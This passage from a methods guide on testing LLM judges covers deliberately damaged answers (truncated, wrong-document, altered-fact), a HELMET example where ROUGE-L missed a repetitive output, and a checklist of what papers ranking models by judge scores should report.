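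| Truncated | Delete the second half | Ignores missing content |
| Wrong document | Use a good answer about another document | Rewards fluent writing whatever its subject |
| Fact altered | Change one name, number or outcome | Misses factual errors |

The altered fact must be one the judge can check against its evidence, which may be only the reference answer. Even a real error can change a claim-based score only slightly, since reversing one of 20 claims lowers recall by just 0.05. Shuffling may leave recall and precision unchanged, so in claim-based grading it mainly tests the fluency verdict.

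If the judge ranks the original higher in all 50 pairs, its true failure rate for that kind of damage is probably below 6%. A human study isn't worth running on a judge that fails this test, though a judge that passes can still have serious biases.

The same copies are useful for testing overlap scores. On HELMET's novel summarization task, a Mistral model produced an output that repeated one sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times. That output scored 12.3 on ROUGE-L, almost the same as Mistral-7B v0.1's average of 12.4 on the task, while GPT-4o, as the judge, gave it zero.

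### What to report

A paper that ranks models by an LLM judge's scores should report:

- the judge's exact version and settings, the full prompt, and whether the judge saw the reference answer, the source document or both
- the number of documents, questions and models in the human-graded sample, the input lengths, and how the researchers chose the questions
- who the graders were, how many graded each answer, and how well they agreed with each other
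- the judge's agreement with people on single answers, and separately on the ranking of models, with the number of models
- the judge's error rates or average deviation from people's grades for each model
- the result of any replacement test, with the tolerance and whether the researchers set it in advance
- confidence intervals for the differences between models, and whether the bootstrap resampled questions or documents
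- the number of ties, reversed verdicts and unusable replies
- the results of the checks with damaged answers.

Researchers should publish the models' outputs, the human grades and the judge's verdicts for every question. If the interval for the difference between two models includes zero, researchers should report that the test didn't show a difference between them instead of ranking one above the other.
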